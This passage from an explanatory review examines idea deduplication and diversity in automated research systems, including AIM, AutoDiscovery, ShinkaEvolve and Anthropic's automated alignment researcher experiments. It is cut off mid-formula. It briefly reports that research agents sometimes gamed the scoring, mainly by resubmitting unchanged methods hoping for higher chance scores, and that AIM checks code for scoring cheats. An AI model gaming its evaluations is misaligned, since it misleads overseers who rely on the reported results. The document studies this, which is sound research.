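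The authors' questions had slightly more similar embeddings to the background papers than GPT-5.5's did, with an average cosine similarity of 0.612 compared with 0.590 when there was one background paper. A filter that treated embedding distance from earlier papers as novelty would therefore have favoured GPT-5.5's questions, which experts considered narrow.

Experts also often disagree. For *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 105 computer-science researchers made more than 6,000 blind comparisons between machine-written ideas. Researchers who judged the same pair agreed on novelty 54.4% of the time. They could also answer that the two ideas tied or that both were bad, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 56.1% from 2024. The ranking of the systems was much more stable. Rankings based on a random half of the researchers had an average correlation of 0.98 with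 the full ranking. Expert comparisons can therefore show which system writes better ideas, even when one expert's verdict is a poor basis for deleting a particular idea.

A novelty label may not predict which ideas researchers will pursue either. *ShadowMiner v1* (Choi, 2026) describes a company's system that wrote hypotheses from papers published before 2026 and labelled each as new or already existing. Later papers matched 12 of the 21 hypotheses labelled as existing (57%) and 24 of the 71 labelled as new (34%). The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.054), and language models made all the judgments. Choi suggests that the "existing" hypotheses may have come from busy fields, where researchers are likely to keep publishing on similar subjects. Keeping only the hypotheses labelled as new would have discarded a third of those that later papers matched.

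## Whether testing more distinct ideas finds better results

Removing duplicate ideas leaves room to test others, but this matters only if the others produce better results. Several groups have tested whether they do, using systems that run their own experiments. Removing duplicates during a search increases the number of different findings, but the evidence that it improves the best result is mixed.

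### Searching over ideas or refining solutions

*AIM* (Choi, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways for an automated system to use a limited number of experiments. An idea-driven system picks a research idea, has a coding agent implement it, and uses the result to pick the next idea. A solution-driven system starts from a working program and keeps changing it, guided by the program's score, so it has no list of ideas to deduplicate.

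A solution-driven search can test many programs without trying many ideas. If four programs in a row use approaches A, A, A and B, the search has tested four programs but only two approaches. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) measured how narrow such a search can become. For each of 50 different prompts, a language model modified a program 300 times in a row. The median run produced only about ten different program structures, because most edits made small substitutions within a structure the model had already used.

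An idea-driven system can avoid this by choosing distinct ideas on purpose. But it may give up on a good idea before the code is good enough to show the idea's value.

### How AIM chooses what to test

AIM (Agentic Idea Manager) is a system from researchers at Google and the University of Wisconsin–Madison. It starts with about ten ideas and repeats six steps.

1. A language model sorts the whole pool into two to five clusters by mechanism, assumption or approach. It does this afresh each round, so an idea can change clusters as results come in.
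2. The model ranks the clusters by promise, then ranks the untested ideas within each cluster.
3. It assigns ideas to several branches that run in parallel. For each branch, it decides whether to exploit a cluster that has done well or explore a less-tested one. It makes the same choice within the cluster, between a top-ranked idea and a less certain one.
4. A coding agent in each branch implements its idea and improves the code over several runs.
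5. A language model checks that the code implements the idea and hasn't cheated on the scoring.
6. The model adds up to three new ideas per branch. It can refine, combine or repair earlier ideas, or propose something unrelated.

AIM handles repetition by spreading branches over clusters and never deletes an idea because it resembles another, so its results are more informative about clustering and ranking than about deduplication.

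The check in step 5 matters for any pipeline that compares new ideas with tested ones. In one case, the idea was to use the compiler's standard exponential function instead of a custom approximation, but the coding agent used the approximation. AIM rewrote the idea to match the code. Without that correction, a deduplication filter could later discard the original idea as already tested, although nobody had tried it.

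### A round with 33 ideas

One of AIM's tasks was to choose 5,000 training examples from a pool of 50,000, so that a small language model trained on them would follow instructions well. By the third round, AIM had 33 ideas and had tested eight of them. The language model sorted them into four clusters.

| Rank | Cluster | Ideas | Tested | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Balancing the sample by source and other metadata | 7 | 1 | 0.377 |
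| 2 | Fixed rules and varied vocabulary | 9 | 3 | 0.285 |
| 3 | Difficulty for the untrained model, and training order | 8 | 2 | 0.193 |
| 4 | Trial answers and language-model judges | 9 | 2 | 0.137 |

AIM sent two branches to the top cluster. One took the highest-ranked idea, which balanced the examples across sources and filtered out short answers. It scored 0.119. The other took an idea ranked fifth out of six, which balanced the examples across topics found by clustering the texts. It scored 0.377, equal to the best result so far.

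A filter that defined the mechanism broadly, as "balance the sample across groups", would have merged these two ideas and might have kept the worse one. But the evidence is weak because each idea has only one result. The gap between them is also only about 2.6 percentage points of accuracy, since the scale runs from 0 at 38% accuracy to 1 at 48%.

### Results on ten tasks

Choi and colleagues compared AIM with other systems on ten tasks, with all systems using Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each system could run up to 300 experiments on each of the first five tasks and 60 on each of the rest, within a time limit. The table includes ScientistOne, the strongest idea-driven competitor, and AdaEvolve, the solution-driven system with the highest average. Scores are on a scale from 0 to 100 and are averaged over three runs.

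| Task | AIM | ScientistOne | AdaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Attention | 90.5 | 86.2 | 85.3 |
| Radix sort | 69.5 | 68.7 | 62.4 |
| Fourier transform | 56.5 | 55.9 | 55.6 |
| AES encryption | 66.4 | 65.3 | 65.9 |
| Spatial range queries | 52.1 | 50.9 | 47.3 |
| Video prediction | 61.5 | 57.3 | – |
| Training-data selection | 61.8 | 45.1 | 82.7 |
| Huffman decoding | 43.4 | 43.0 | 23.3 |
| Number-theoretic transform | 59.0 | 56.9 | 54.9 |
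| Point matching | 53.5 | 52.1 | 18.4 |

AIM had the highest average in both groups of tasks and came first on seven of the ten. Several of its leads were under one point, too small to mean much with three runs. The limits on experiments and time also don't equalise token use. On Flash Attention, a task about speeding up a core calculation in language models, AIM used about 90 million input tokens, while one solution-driven system used half a million and scored 76.3.

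The clear exception is training-data selection, where AdaEvolve scored 82.7 and AIM 61.8. Choi and colleagues suggest that success on this task depends more on tuning the details of one recipe, such as its keyword filters and length limits, than on trying different strategies. AdaEvolve can keep building on its best program, though it also maintains several populations of programs and shifts effort between them according to recent progress (*AdaEvolve*, 2026).

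AIM refines solutions too. If it divides 300 runs among 25 branches, each idea gets 12 runs. The best way to split a budget between new ideas and further work on old ones depends on the task.

A wide search doesn't guarantee a high score. Choi and colleagues measured each system's spread as the average cosine distance between embeddings of the programs it wrote. On Flash Attention, AdaEvolve's spread was about a quarter of AIM's (0.030 against 0.115), but it scored only five points lower. On radix sort, Arbor had the widest spread of the six systems but scored only about 58.

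### What clustering and ranking add

To see which parts of AIM mattered, Choi and colleagues removed or replaced them on Flash Attention. The ± figures are standard errors.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full AIM | 90.5 ± 0.8 |
| Ranking, no clusters | 89.0 ± 0.4 |
| Language-model clusters, no ranking | 87.9 ± 1.2 |
| No clusters or ranking | 85.9 ± 2.7 |
| Embedding clusters, with ranking | 83.4 ± 2.8 |

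Removing both clustering and ranking lowered the score from 90.5 to 85.9. Most of that drop seems to come from losing the ranking, because the language model's clusters added only 1.5 points when ranking was kept. The whole 4.6-point drop is only about 1.6 times its standard error, so chance could explain it.

The embedding result is more relevant to deduplication. Replacing the language model's clusters with clusters of embeddings gave the lowest score. That version still ranked its ideas, so it is best compared with the version that ranked ideas without clustering them, which scored 5.6 points higher. Choi and colleagues think general-purpose embeddings miss the differences that matter for a particular task. The result comes from a few runs on one task, but it fits the evidence that embeddings are weak at comparing methods within a topic.

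### The chance of testing a good direction

Choi and colleagues also calculate when it helps to test more distinct directions. Suppose a task has *K* directions, of which *G* are competitive, meaning that their best achievable result is close to the best possible. If a team tests *C* distinct directions at random, the chance that at least one is competitive is

P = 1 − binom(K − G, C) / binom(K, C)

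binom(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the share of all possible selections that contain no competitive direction.

If a team has 40 directions, two of them competitive, and tests 14 at random, it fails only if both competitive directions are among the 26 it leaves out. The chance of this is 26/40 × 25/39 = 0.42, so the team succeeds 58% of the time. The next table shows how the chance of success changes with the number of tests and the number of competitive directions.

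| Distinct directions tested | 2 of 40 competitive | 10 of 40 competitive |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24% | 78% |
| 10 | 44% | 96% |
| 14 | 58% | 99% |
| 27 | 90% | Over 99% |

If four of the 14 experiments repeat others, the team tests only ten directions. Its chance of success falls from 58% to 44% when two directions are competitive, but from 99% to 96% when ten are. Missed duplicates therefore lower the chance of success more when few directions are competitive.

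Choi and colleagues also give a simpler rule that (*K*/*G*) ln(1/δ) distinct directions are enough for a success rate of at least 1 − δ. For a 50% success rate in this example, the rule gives 20 × 0.69, or about 14 directions. The rule overestimates the number needed when the pool is small. For a 90% success rate it gives 46 directions, more than the pool contains, while the exact formula gives only 27.

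### What the calculation leaves out

The formula assumes that the directions are exchangeable, meaning that before any tests each is equally likely to be competitive, and that a failed test gives no information about which of the others to try next.

Real searches have more information than the formula uses. On five tasks, AIM's ranking of its clusters had an average correlation of about 0.71 with the clusters' later results. A team with a ranking this good should need fewer tests than the formula gives, but could need more if the ranking is misleading. Related ideas may also succeed or fail together, in which case testing a second idea from a successful cluster is better than picking at random.

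The formula also assumes that one test reveals a direction's full value. Suppose instead that a single attempt reveals a competitive direction only half the time, perhaps because of coding errors. The chance of success with 14 tests then falls from 58% to 32%. If every direction needs two attempts before it shows any promise, 14 single attempts would find nothing, and the team would do better to try seven directions twice each.

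### How false merges change the odds

Suppose a filter wrongly removes ten of the 40 directions at random, and the team tests 14 of the remaining 30. Its chance of success is still 58%, because a random 14 of a random 30 is a random 14 of the original 40. Random false merges don't lower the team's chance of success as long as it has more distinct directions left than it can test.

The lost directions make the odds look better than they are. A team that doesn't know about them would put *K* = 30 and *G* = 2 into the formula and get 72%. It would also expect certain success if it tested all 30, but the true chance is 94%, because there is a 6% chance that the filter removed both competitive directions.

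False merges are unlikely to be random, so this arithmetic may overstate the case for strict filters when experiments are scarce. Filters based on embeddings tend to remove ideas with common wording or many neighbours. If those ideas are better than average, as Kornish and Ulrich found for product ideas, good directions are more likely to be lost. In the example, removing one of the two competitive directions would leave 39 directions with only one competitive, and 14 tests would then find it 36% of the time.

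### Discarding duplicates during the search

AutoDiscovery, the system that tests hypotheses about a dataset, originally merged duplicates only after its search ended, so it still ran the repeated experiments. Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, moved the same procedure into the search. The system now discards a candidate before testing it if it repeats a tested hypothesis or another candidate.

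They also changed how the system chooses among the remaining candidates.

- It skips hypotheses that earlier results already imply. A language model estimates how likely a hypothesis is to be true, with and without seeing the 25 most similar earlier findings. If the estimates differ by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, the system skips the hypothesis.
- It prefers the candidate that is least similar, on average, to its 25 nearest tested hypotheses.

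These rules catch different kinds of repetition. If the system has found that coastal towns have higher rents, the claim that they don't is not a duplicate, but the earlier result already answers it. A reworded copy of an unsurprising finding would barely change the model's estimate, so only deduplication would remove it.

Agarwal and colleagues ran each version three times on each of five datasets, with 500 experiments per run. They counted a finding as surprising if the experiment moved the language model's estimate, which already took earlier findings into account, by at least 0.3. The full method produced 30.63% more of these findings than the standard search (about 41 more), and 13.37% more than the standard search with the same deduplication (about 21 more).

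The gain from deduplication alone follows from these two figures. Dividing 1.3063 by 1.1337 gives 1.152, a gain of about 15%.

| Search | Surprising findings (approximate) | Gain over previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 134 | – |
| With deduplication during the search | 154 | 15% |
| With the other changes as well | 175 | 13% |

The paper's appendix subtracts 13.37 from 30.63 and credits the difference, 17.26 percentage points, to the new ways of choosing hypotheses. But that difference should be credited to deduplication, and it is slightly too high because the two percentages have different baselines. The ablation also suggests that deduplication is the most important of the three changes. Removing it from the full method reduced the number of surprising findings the most, while removing the preference for dissimilar candidates reduced it the least.

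This is the best direct evidence that deduplication saves effort, but the measure favours deduplication. A repeated finding is unlikely to surprise a model that has just read the original, so almost any new hypothesis has a better chance of counting as surprising. A surprising finding also needn't be important. Agarwal and colleagues don't report how many distinct hypotheses the filter discarded, and they acknowledge that their method may suppress hypotheses worth revisiting with stronger evidence.

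Removing duplicates also leaves a lot of redundancy. Experts in neuroscience and social science reviewed hypotheses that the original system had flagged as surprising, and judged that earlier findings were already informative about 13 of 44 in neuroscience and 8 of 32 in social science.

### Diversity and the best single result

Comparisons between research agents suggest that agents with more diverse ideas tend to perform better. *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2025) found that the diversity of an agent's ideas predicts its score on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, according to *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026). *FML-bench* (2025) found a similar pattern among agents that used the same language model, but diversity was not decisive when the agent stayed the same and the model changed. Agents differ in many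 other ways, so these comparisons can't show that adding diversity would raise a score.

Experiments that add or remove a filter are more informative, but their results conflict. Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025) tested a filter in *ShinkaEvolve* on the problem of packing 26 circles into a square. Their system embeds each new program and, before running it, rejects any whose similarity to an earlier program is above 0.95. They report substantially better results with the filter than without it. Adding a language-model judge helped only slightly.

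Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026), in *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, tried similar filters on five tasks, including the same circle problem. They used 12 search methods, combining four ways of prompting for changes with three ways of choosing earlier solutions to build on. The table shows average best results for four of the tasks. Lower is better for cost and route length, and higher is better for the other two.

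| Filter | Scheduling cost | Route length | Circle packing | Prompt accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9 | 1,719 | 2.44 | 53% |
| Similarity above 0.95 | 95.8 | 1,777 | 2.19 | 53% |
| Similarity above 0.8 | 91.7 | 1,775 | 2.34 | 52% |
| Above 0.95, with a judge | 95.9 | 1,744 | 2.33 | 53% |
| Above 0.8, with a judge | 94.8 | 1,735 | 2.26 | 51% |
| Exact copies only | 93.9 | 1,721 | 2.04 | 52% |

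No filter helped consistently. Most differences are within the margin of error, but the two filters that used only similarity made routes about 3% longer, a clearer loss. Results on the fifth task, moving data between cloud providers, hardly changed.

The studies' different budgets may explain part of the disagreement. Sakarvadia and colleagues fixed the number of tokens that the model could spend on writing solutions. A rejected solution has already used its tokens, so filtering it out didn't free any for extra attempts. Lange and colleagues measured progress by the number of programs they ran, and rejecting a program beforehand saves a run. Pipelines for research ideas are closer to the second case, because testing an idea usually takes far more resources than writing it.

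Refinement also depends on small changes, which a filter can reject as duplicates. On the scheduling task, unfiltered programs had an average similarity of 0.98 to one another, so a threshold of 0.8 would reject many ordinary improvements.

Sakarvadia and colleagues found that the median score of a search's first 15 solutions helped to predict its best final score more than diversity did. They therefore used part of the budget for independent attempts and then refined the best of them. This improved the results of three established systems by 2% to 21%. When they selected a starting set of 15 solutions, a similarity threshold of 0.98 removed enough near-copies. Stricter thresholds made the set more varied but admitted weaker solutions, and the final results were worse.

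A pipeline can't apply this rule directly to untested research ideas, because they have no scores yet. It could run a short, small experiment on several similar ideas and drop the weaker ones, provided that early results predict later ones for that kind of task.

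## Idea diversity in two automated alignment research experiments

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend. An automated alignment researcher (AAR) is an AI agent that proposes, runs and analyses alignment experiments with little human direction. In 2026, researchers from Anthropic and its fellowship programme published two experiments with teams of AARs. In the April experiment, a team made much faster progress when each agent started from a different research direction. In the August experiment, teams that started from more varied ideas did no better than the others.

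Both experiments used outcome-gradable tasks, which software can score automatically, for example on a held-out test set. To limit repetition, both used a shared forum where the agents could read one another's results, and some runs also used different starting points. Neither experiment used a similarity threshold for this purpose.

### A strong student with a weak teacher

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had their agents work on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a capable model using only the labels of a less capable one. This stands in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. The teacher was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with four billion. The student had to learn which of two chatbot replies people prefer.

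The score is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the student's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the teacher were right 60% of the time and the ceiling were 80%, a student at 64.6% would have a PGR of 0.23, and a student at 79.4% would have a PGR of 0.97.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours at a cost of about $18,000.

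The score of 0.97 probably overstates how well the methods would work elsewhere, because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that, on new datasets, the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the results on code worse. When Wen and colleagues applied a method with a PGR of 0.78 to Claude Sonnet 4 in Anthropic's production training system, they found no measurable gain.

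### Agents with and without assigned directions

Wen and colleagues compared an undirected team of nine agents, who chose freely what to work on, with a directed team of nine, who each received a different direction. The researchers described these directions as "very ambiguous and short" (quoted in the newsletter Import AI, 2026). One example was to combine weak-to-strong supervision with unsupervised elicitation, which draws out what a model already knows without using labels. According to Anthropic, another agent was told to use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and another to give the training examples different weights.

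The directed team progressed much faster and finished with a higher score. The undirected agents quickly settled on similar ideas but still reached almost three times the human baseline, which would put their score a little under 0.69.

To measure variety, Wen and colleagues had Claude assign each idea to one of eleven method families, including data filtering, self-training (where a model learns from its own predictions), evolutionary methods, confidence weighting, ensembles of models, and methods that use a model's internal activity. At each step, they calculated the Shannon entropy of the active agents' method families, which measures how evenly the agents were spread across them. The undirected team's entropy soon collapsed as its agents gathered in a few families, such as self-training, while the directed team's agents stayed spread out.

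Any late fall in entropy could be partly due to agents finishing. The researchers kept every step with at least five active agents, and the maximum possible entropy drops from 3.17 bits with nine agents to 2.32 with five. This would affect both teams, so it can't explain the difference between them unless one team's agents stopped earlier.

A bigger limitation is that each setting had only one team. The nine agents in a team also read one another's findings, so they don't count as nine independent trials. Assigning directions also gives each agent information, in addition to making the team's work more varied. An agent told to use interpretability tools may do better because this is good advice, whatever the other agents are doing. A third team whose agents all received the same direction would have helped to separate the two effects.

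### A pool of ideas written in advance

During development, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific research ideas before the experiments began, which is closer to the usual pipeline. This worked much worse than giving agents vague directions and letting them propose specific ideas as they worked.

The first reason they give is that the pool of ideas was heavily skewed towards a few directions, including self-training, much like the undirected team's ideas. Extra rounds of sampling, verification and debate reduced the skew but didn't eliminate it. The second reason is that many ideas sounded well-founded but didn't work. Agents that had committed to these ideas kept using computing time on them after an early bad result, when they would otherwise have moved it elsewhere.

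This finding bears more directly on deduplication than any other from the two experiments, but it is among the least documented. Wen and colleagues give no scores for it and say that they didn't validate their development findings at full scale. Since both problems were present, it is unclear how much of the poor performance came from the skew. Even a pool with no duplicates might have done worse than agents that could change their plans. Removing duplicates also couldn't have supplied ideas for directions that Claude had barely considered.

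Wen and colleagues discuss evolutionary search, which can force variety by giving extra weight to neglected directions but selects and modifies ideas using only their scores. If training fails because of a bad setting, the search may drop the whole direction, while an agent that reads the training logs could fix the setting and try again.

Agents also did worse when given a fixed sequence of steps, from proposing an idea to analysing the results, than when given no prescribed workflow. Without one, they often ran a small test of an idea's main assumption before starting a full training run.

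### Ten alignment failures

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*) gave teams of AARs ten separate problems. Each was a bad behaviour that public benchmarks can measure, such as deception or sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth). The AARs had to fix these behaviours in small models, with about two to seven billion parameters.

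For each problem, four agents first wrote a shared survey of published methods. Five AARs running Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each AAR would read the survey and its team's leaderboard, rank a few candidate methods, and describe its first choice in a short paper. After another model checked the code, the AAR trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and shared the result with its team.

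The main score is based on how much of the gap to a perfect result a method closes on each of three to five benchmarks, combined with a geometric mean. A method that closes 80%, 50% and 20% of the gap on three benchmarks scores 43%. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero overall.

The agents proposed 1,601 methods in total. Most used one of three kinds of training:

- supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate example answers
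- preference optimisation, where it learns to favour the better of two answers
- self-distillation, where it learns to match outputs that it produced itself under more favourable conditions

| Failure | Methods | Most common training method | Share | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 44 | Preference optimisation | 100% | 96% |
| Sycophancy | 216 | Self-distillation | 98% | 26% |
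| Privacy violation | 209 | Supervised fine-tuning | 96% | 57% |
| Power seeking | 125 | Preference optimisation | 95% | 41% |
| Prompt injection | 149 | Supervised fine-tuning | 94% | 79% |
| Deception | 162 | Supervised fine-tuning | 90% | 82% |
| Hallucination | 200 | Supervised fine-tuning | 88% | 40% |
| Social bias | 169 | Preference optimisation | 61% | 60% |
| Jailbreaks | 150 | Supervised fine-tuning | 59% | 67% |
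| Concealing uncertainty | 177 | Supervised fine-tuning | 51% | 39% |

Chen and colleagues attribute this concentration to the dominant literature on each failure. Nearly all of the sycophancy methods, for example, built on one 2023 paper. But on jailbreaks and concealing uncertainty, the agents switched from supervised fine-tuning to preference optimisation about halfway through, once preference optimisation was scoring better.

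Concentration and score were almost unrelated across the ten failures, with a correlation of about 0.16 between the last two columns. Work on reward hacking and work on sycophancy were each almost entirely devoted to one training method, yet these failures had the highest and lowest scores. The failures also differ in difficulty, so comparing them is a weak test of whether variety helps.

### A second way to sort the same methods

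Chen and colleagues also sorted the methods into narrower families, using a separate list of seven to ten families for each failure. Claude Opus 4.8 drew up these lists from the published literature. The researchers then calculated the entropy of every stretch of 41 consecutive methods.

By this measure, most teams settled on one family partway through a run. Only for privacy violation, hallucination and reward hacking did the agents keep exploring to the end. These failures look among the least varied in the table, where 96%, 88% and 100% of their methods, respectively, used the same kind of training. Whether the reward-hacking search looks narrow or varied therefore depends on which list of categories is used.

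### Variety and score over a run

Chen and colleagues conclude that the breadth of exploration doesn't correlate with performance. They base this on average diversity declining only slightly during the ten runs while the best score kept improving. The entropy was about half its maximum throughout. With eight families, that would be 1.5 bits, equivalent to about 2.8 equally used families.

These curves can't show whether diversity mattered. The best score so far can never fall, so it would rise over time either way. And if diversity hardly changes, there is little variation to compare with the score.

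The same curves show that the best score reached about 80% of its final value in the first quarter of a run. Early progress is normal in any search that keeps its best result, so this does not by itself show that the exploratory phase is the productive one, as Chen and colleagues take it to suggest. If every method's score were a random number between 0 and 1, with no learning, the expected best score after 40 of 160 methods would already be about 98% of its final value.

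Starting otherwise similar teams with different amounts of variety is a better test, and Chen and colleagues did this too.

### Starting from human ideas

For a separate comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety had written 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures, spending up to eight hours on each. Chen and colleagues used some of these as starting points for jailbreak teams. They ran three types of team, seven times each:

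- teams with no human idea
- teams whose five agents all received the same human idea, with a different idea in each run
- teams whose five agents each received a different one of the seven human ideas for jailbreaks

They measured diversity over 11 methods at a time, using eight families of defence against jailbreaks. The teams with five different ideas began at 1.9 bits, equivalent to 3.7 equally used families, compared with 1.5 bits, or 2.8 families, for the teams with one shared idea. The five-idea teams' advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half of the runs, all three types of team were near 0.4 bits, roughly what ten methods from one family and one from another would give.

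The extra variety didn't improve the results. The three types of team had similar scores throughout, and those with no human idea finished slightly ahead. Chen and colleagues also compared 30 unguided runs with 30 that each began with one human idea, across all seven failures, and again found similar performance.

This experiment is stronger evidence than the April comparison because it had seven runs per type and a shared-idea control. But it only tests variety at the start, so we can't tell from it what would have happened if the teams had stayed varied. Agents were told to implement the human idea first, but they could abandon it after a fair try if something else clearly worked better. They had good reason to do so, because the best human idea for jailbreaks had closed only 10% of the gap, compared with 67% for the best agent method.

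People and agents also sometimes had the same idea independently. The best human and agent proposals for deception both train a model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives without pressure. The human version concentrates on questions where the model had given in to pressure. The agent's version pairs examples that differ only in whether a statement is true or false, so that the model learns to correct only the false one. Chen and colleagues describe the core mechanism as the same, so a filter that compared mechanisms would probably merge the two. But the agent's version closed more of the gap than any human proposal for deception.

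### Requiring surprising ideas

Chen and colleagues repeated the sycophancy and power-seeking searches with a novelty filter. Claude Sonnet 5 searched the web for earlier work and rated from 1 to 100 how surprising each proposed method would be to a researcher who knew the literature. An agent could train a model only if its proposal scored above 60. Agents could resubmit rejected proposals any number of times.

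They then tested the winning methods with Petri, an auditing tool in which one language model invents scenarios and talks to the trained model, and another rates the trained model's worst behaviour. Nobody had used the audit to select methods in these searches.

| | Sycophancy, no filter | Sycophancy, filter | Power seeking, no filter | Power seeking, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise rating of the winner | 39 | 64 | 42 | 66 |
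| Gap closed on benchmarks | 23% | 34% | 41% | 41% |
| Audit result | Safer | Barely better than untrained | Safer | Much safer |

The filter required higher surprise ratings, so the increase is not an achievement in itself. The benchmark scores show that an agent can meet this requirement without losing performance. In the audits, however, the filter produced a much safer model for power seeking but a less safe one for sycophancy, even though the sycophancy method's benchmark scores had improved.

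One reason may be that small differences near the top of a leaderboard mean little for general behaviour. For deception, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different points on the leaderboard. An average method had a harm score of 5.4 out of 10, compared with 5.7 for the winner and 7.5 for the untrained model. Nearly all the improvement in the audit came from reaching the middle of the leaderboard. A filter that changes which method wins could therefore make the audit result better or worse.

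The sycophancy gain of 11 points is also uncertain, because there was only one filtered run. A different run on the same failure, with no novelty filter, reached 29%.

The filter compares proposals only with published work, so an agent could pass it repeatedly with versions of one surprising idea. Chen and colleagues don't report whether the filtered searches covered more families. Unlimited resubmissions may also reward an agent for describing a familiar method in a more unusual way.

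### Removing the shared forum

The forum and leaderboard were meant to help agents build on one another's work instead of repeating it. Chen and colleagues tested how much these features contributed by removing parts of the system from the sycophancy search and comparing the best scores over the first 150 methods.

| Forum | Literature survey | Internet | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 23.3% |
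| No | Yes | Yes | 17.1% |
| Yes | No | No | 20.7% |
| Yes | Yes, prepared in advance | No | 29.4% |

Without the forum, the score was about six points lower. But each row in the table is a single run, and Chen and colleagues say that repeated runs of the same setup differ by more than the gaps between rows. These results therefore can't establish whether the forum helps.

They also don't show why it would help. A forum lets agents see which ideas others have already tested, which should reduce duplication. It also shows them which method is performing best, which could lead them all to work on the same family of methods. Chen and colleagues don't report how varied the ideas were without the forum, so either effect could have been larger.

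The April development work suggests that how agents search shared findings matters too. Wen and colleagues tried a keyword search, a remote search tool, and copying all findings into each agent's own workspace. Copying worked best, because agents could browse and find results they wouldn't have thought to look for. An agent that searches only for its own description of an idea could easily miss another agent's differently worded version.

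A shared record can't prevent deliberate repetition. Agents in both experiments sometimes gamed the scoring, and in August they most often did this by resubmitting an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance.

### Why the results may differ

The April comparison and the August seeding test differed in more than the task.

| | April | August seeding test |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Weak-to-strong supervision | Jailbreaks |
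| Starting points | Short, vague directions | Detailed human ideas |
| Agents per team | 9 | 5 |
| Runs per condition | 1 | 7 |
| Method families | 11 general ones | 8 specific to jailbreaks |
| Did the extra variety last? | Yes | For about 20 methods |

The last row may matter most. In April, the directed team remained varied and did better. In August, the extra variety soon disappeared, so there was little reason to expect a difference by the end. The two results are compatible if variety helps only when it lasts. A vague direction may be easier to stick to than a specific idea, because an agent can try many methods without abandoning it.

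The April result could also be due to chance, since it comes from one team per setting. A post about similar experiments, *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, reports that independent reruns tend to converge on the same strategies and make the same mistakes. If so, another undirected team would probably also have narrowed its search, though its score might have been different. This convergence also suggests that rerunning a team is a poor way to find new ideas.

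The published literature was also more useful in August. In April, the best published method that the researchers tuned reached a PGR of only 0.23, so agents had to find something much better. In August, every team had a survey with instructions for reproducing methods that other researchers had already used on the same failure. If those methods were good starting points, teams could search narrowly without losing much.

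This seems to have happened with sycophancy. Chen and colleagues also ran the search with only certain kinds of training allowed. With supervised fine-tuning alone, the best score was 6.0% when the agents could use only public data, and 4.5% when they could also construct their own. Adding one form of self-distillation raised that 4.5% to 18.7%, and the unrestricted search reached 26.4%. These were single runs on one model, but the differences are fairly large. The agents that put 98% of their proposals into self-distillation were probably right to avoid plain supervised fine-tuning.

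The share of competitive directions could also matter. The coverage formula from the AIM project showed that testing more directions helps most when few of them can produce a good result. Wen and colleagues describe five of their agents' ideas, which scored 0.93, 0.78, 0.75, 0.68 and 0.62. Only the first is close to the best score of 0.97, which is weak evidence that competitive directions were rare. The five aren't a fair sample, because Wen and colleagues chose them for being interesting.

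Nobody has measured this share for jailbreaks. The unguided teams may have done well because many families work, or because one family works and is easy to find. Assigning one agent to each family for a whole run, and repeating this several times, would show how well each family can perform. It would also test variety that lasts the whole run, which the seeding test didn't.

### Different ideas in the same family

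Both experiments measured diversity by assigning ideas to families, so ideas with different mechanisms count as the same if they share a family. Low entropy therefore doesn't necessarily mean agents were submitting duplicates.

One of the methods the researchers tuned by hand in April trained the student only on labels that the teacher assigned with high confidence. An agent later proposed Overlap Density, which keeps the half of the training examples whose labels best fit the patterns in the student's own embeddings, partly by checking whether similar examples have the same label. Both methods would fit the data-filtering family, but the first relies on the teacher's confidence and the second on what the student has already learned. Overlap Density had a PGR of 0.75, while none of the hand-tuned methods exceeded 0.23.

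The sycophancy search had similar differences within its dominant family. In 74% of the methods, agents used activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity while it generates text. They mostly used it to produce less sycophantic answers for the model to learn from. Steering can affect an experiment's result, but the label "self-distillation" covers methods with and without it.

A single label also poorly describes an idea that combines several methods. The April idea with a PGR of 0.93 reads the strong model's internal activity, weights examples by confidence, improves the model with an evolutionary algorithm, and combines 16 trained copies. It could belong to at least four of the eleven families. If Claude labelled one version as evolutionary and a near-copy as an ensemble, the entropy would rise even though the team had tested almost the same idea twice.

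Families can still show that a search has narrowed when text-based measures miss it. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) followed an agent that repeatedly edited code to improve a model. Between steps 30 and 300, the entropy of its search fell from about 2.5 to 1.7 bits, while a measure of surface diversity stayed between 0.66 and 0.68.

Neither Anthropic experiment reports how many of its ideas used the same mechanism as another idea. The August data would be well suited to this count because the agents described each method in a short paper before seeing any results. Researchers could compare the papers within each family, then check whether pairs with the same mechanism also had similar scores.

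## Choosing a deduplication rule for automated alignment research

How strictly a pipeline should remove duplicates depends largely on how much money and time a test takes. If a test costs a few dollars, repeating one does little harm and losing a distinct idea is usually the worse mistake, but if a test takes days, repeating it may be worse.

### When to test a suspected duplicate

Suppose a filter flags an idea as a probable duplicate. A team should test it anyway if

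p × V > c

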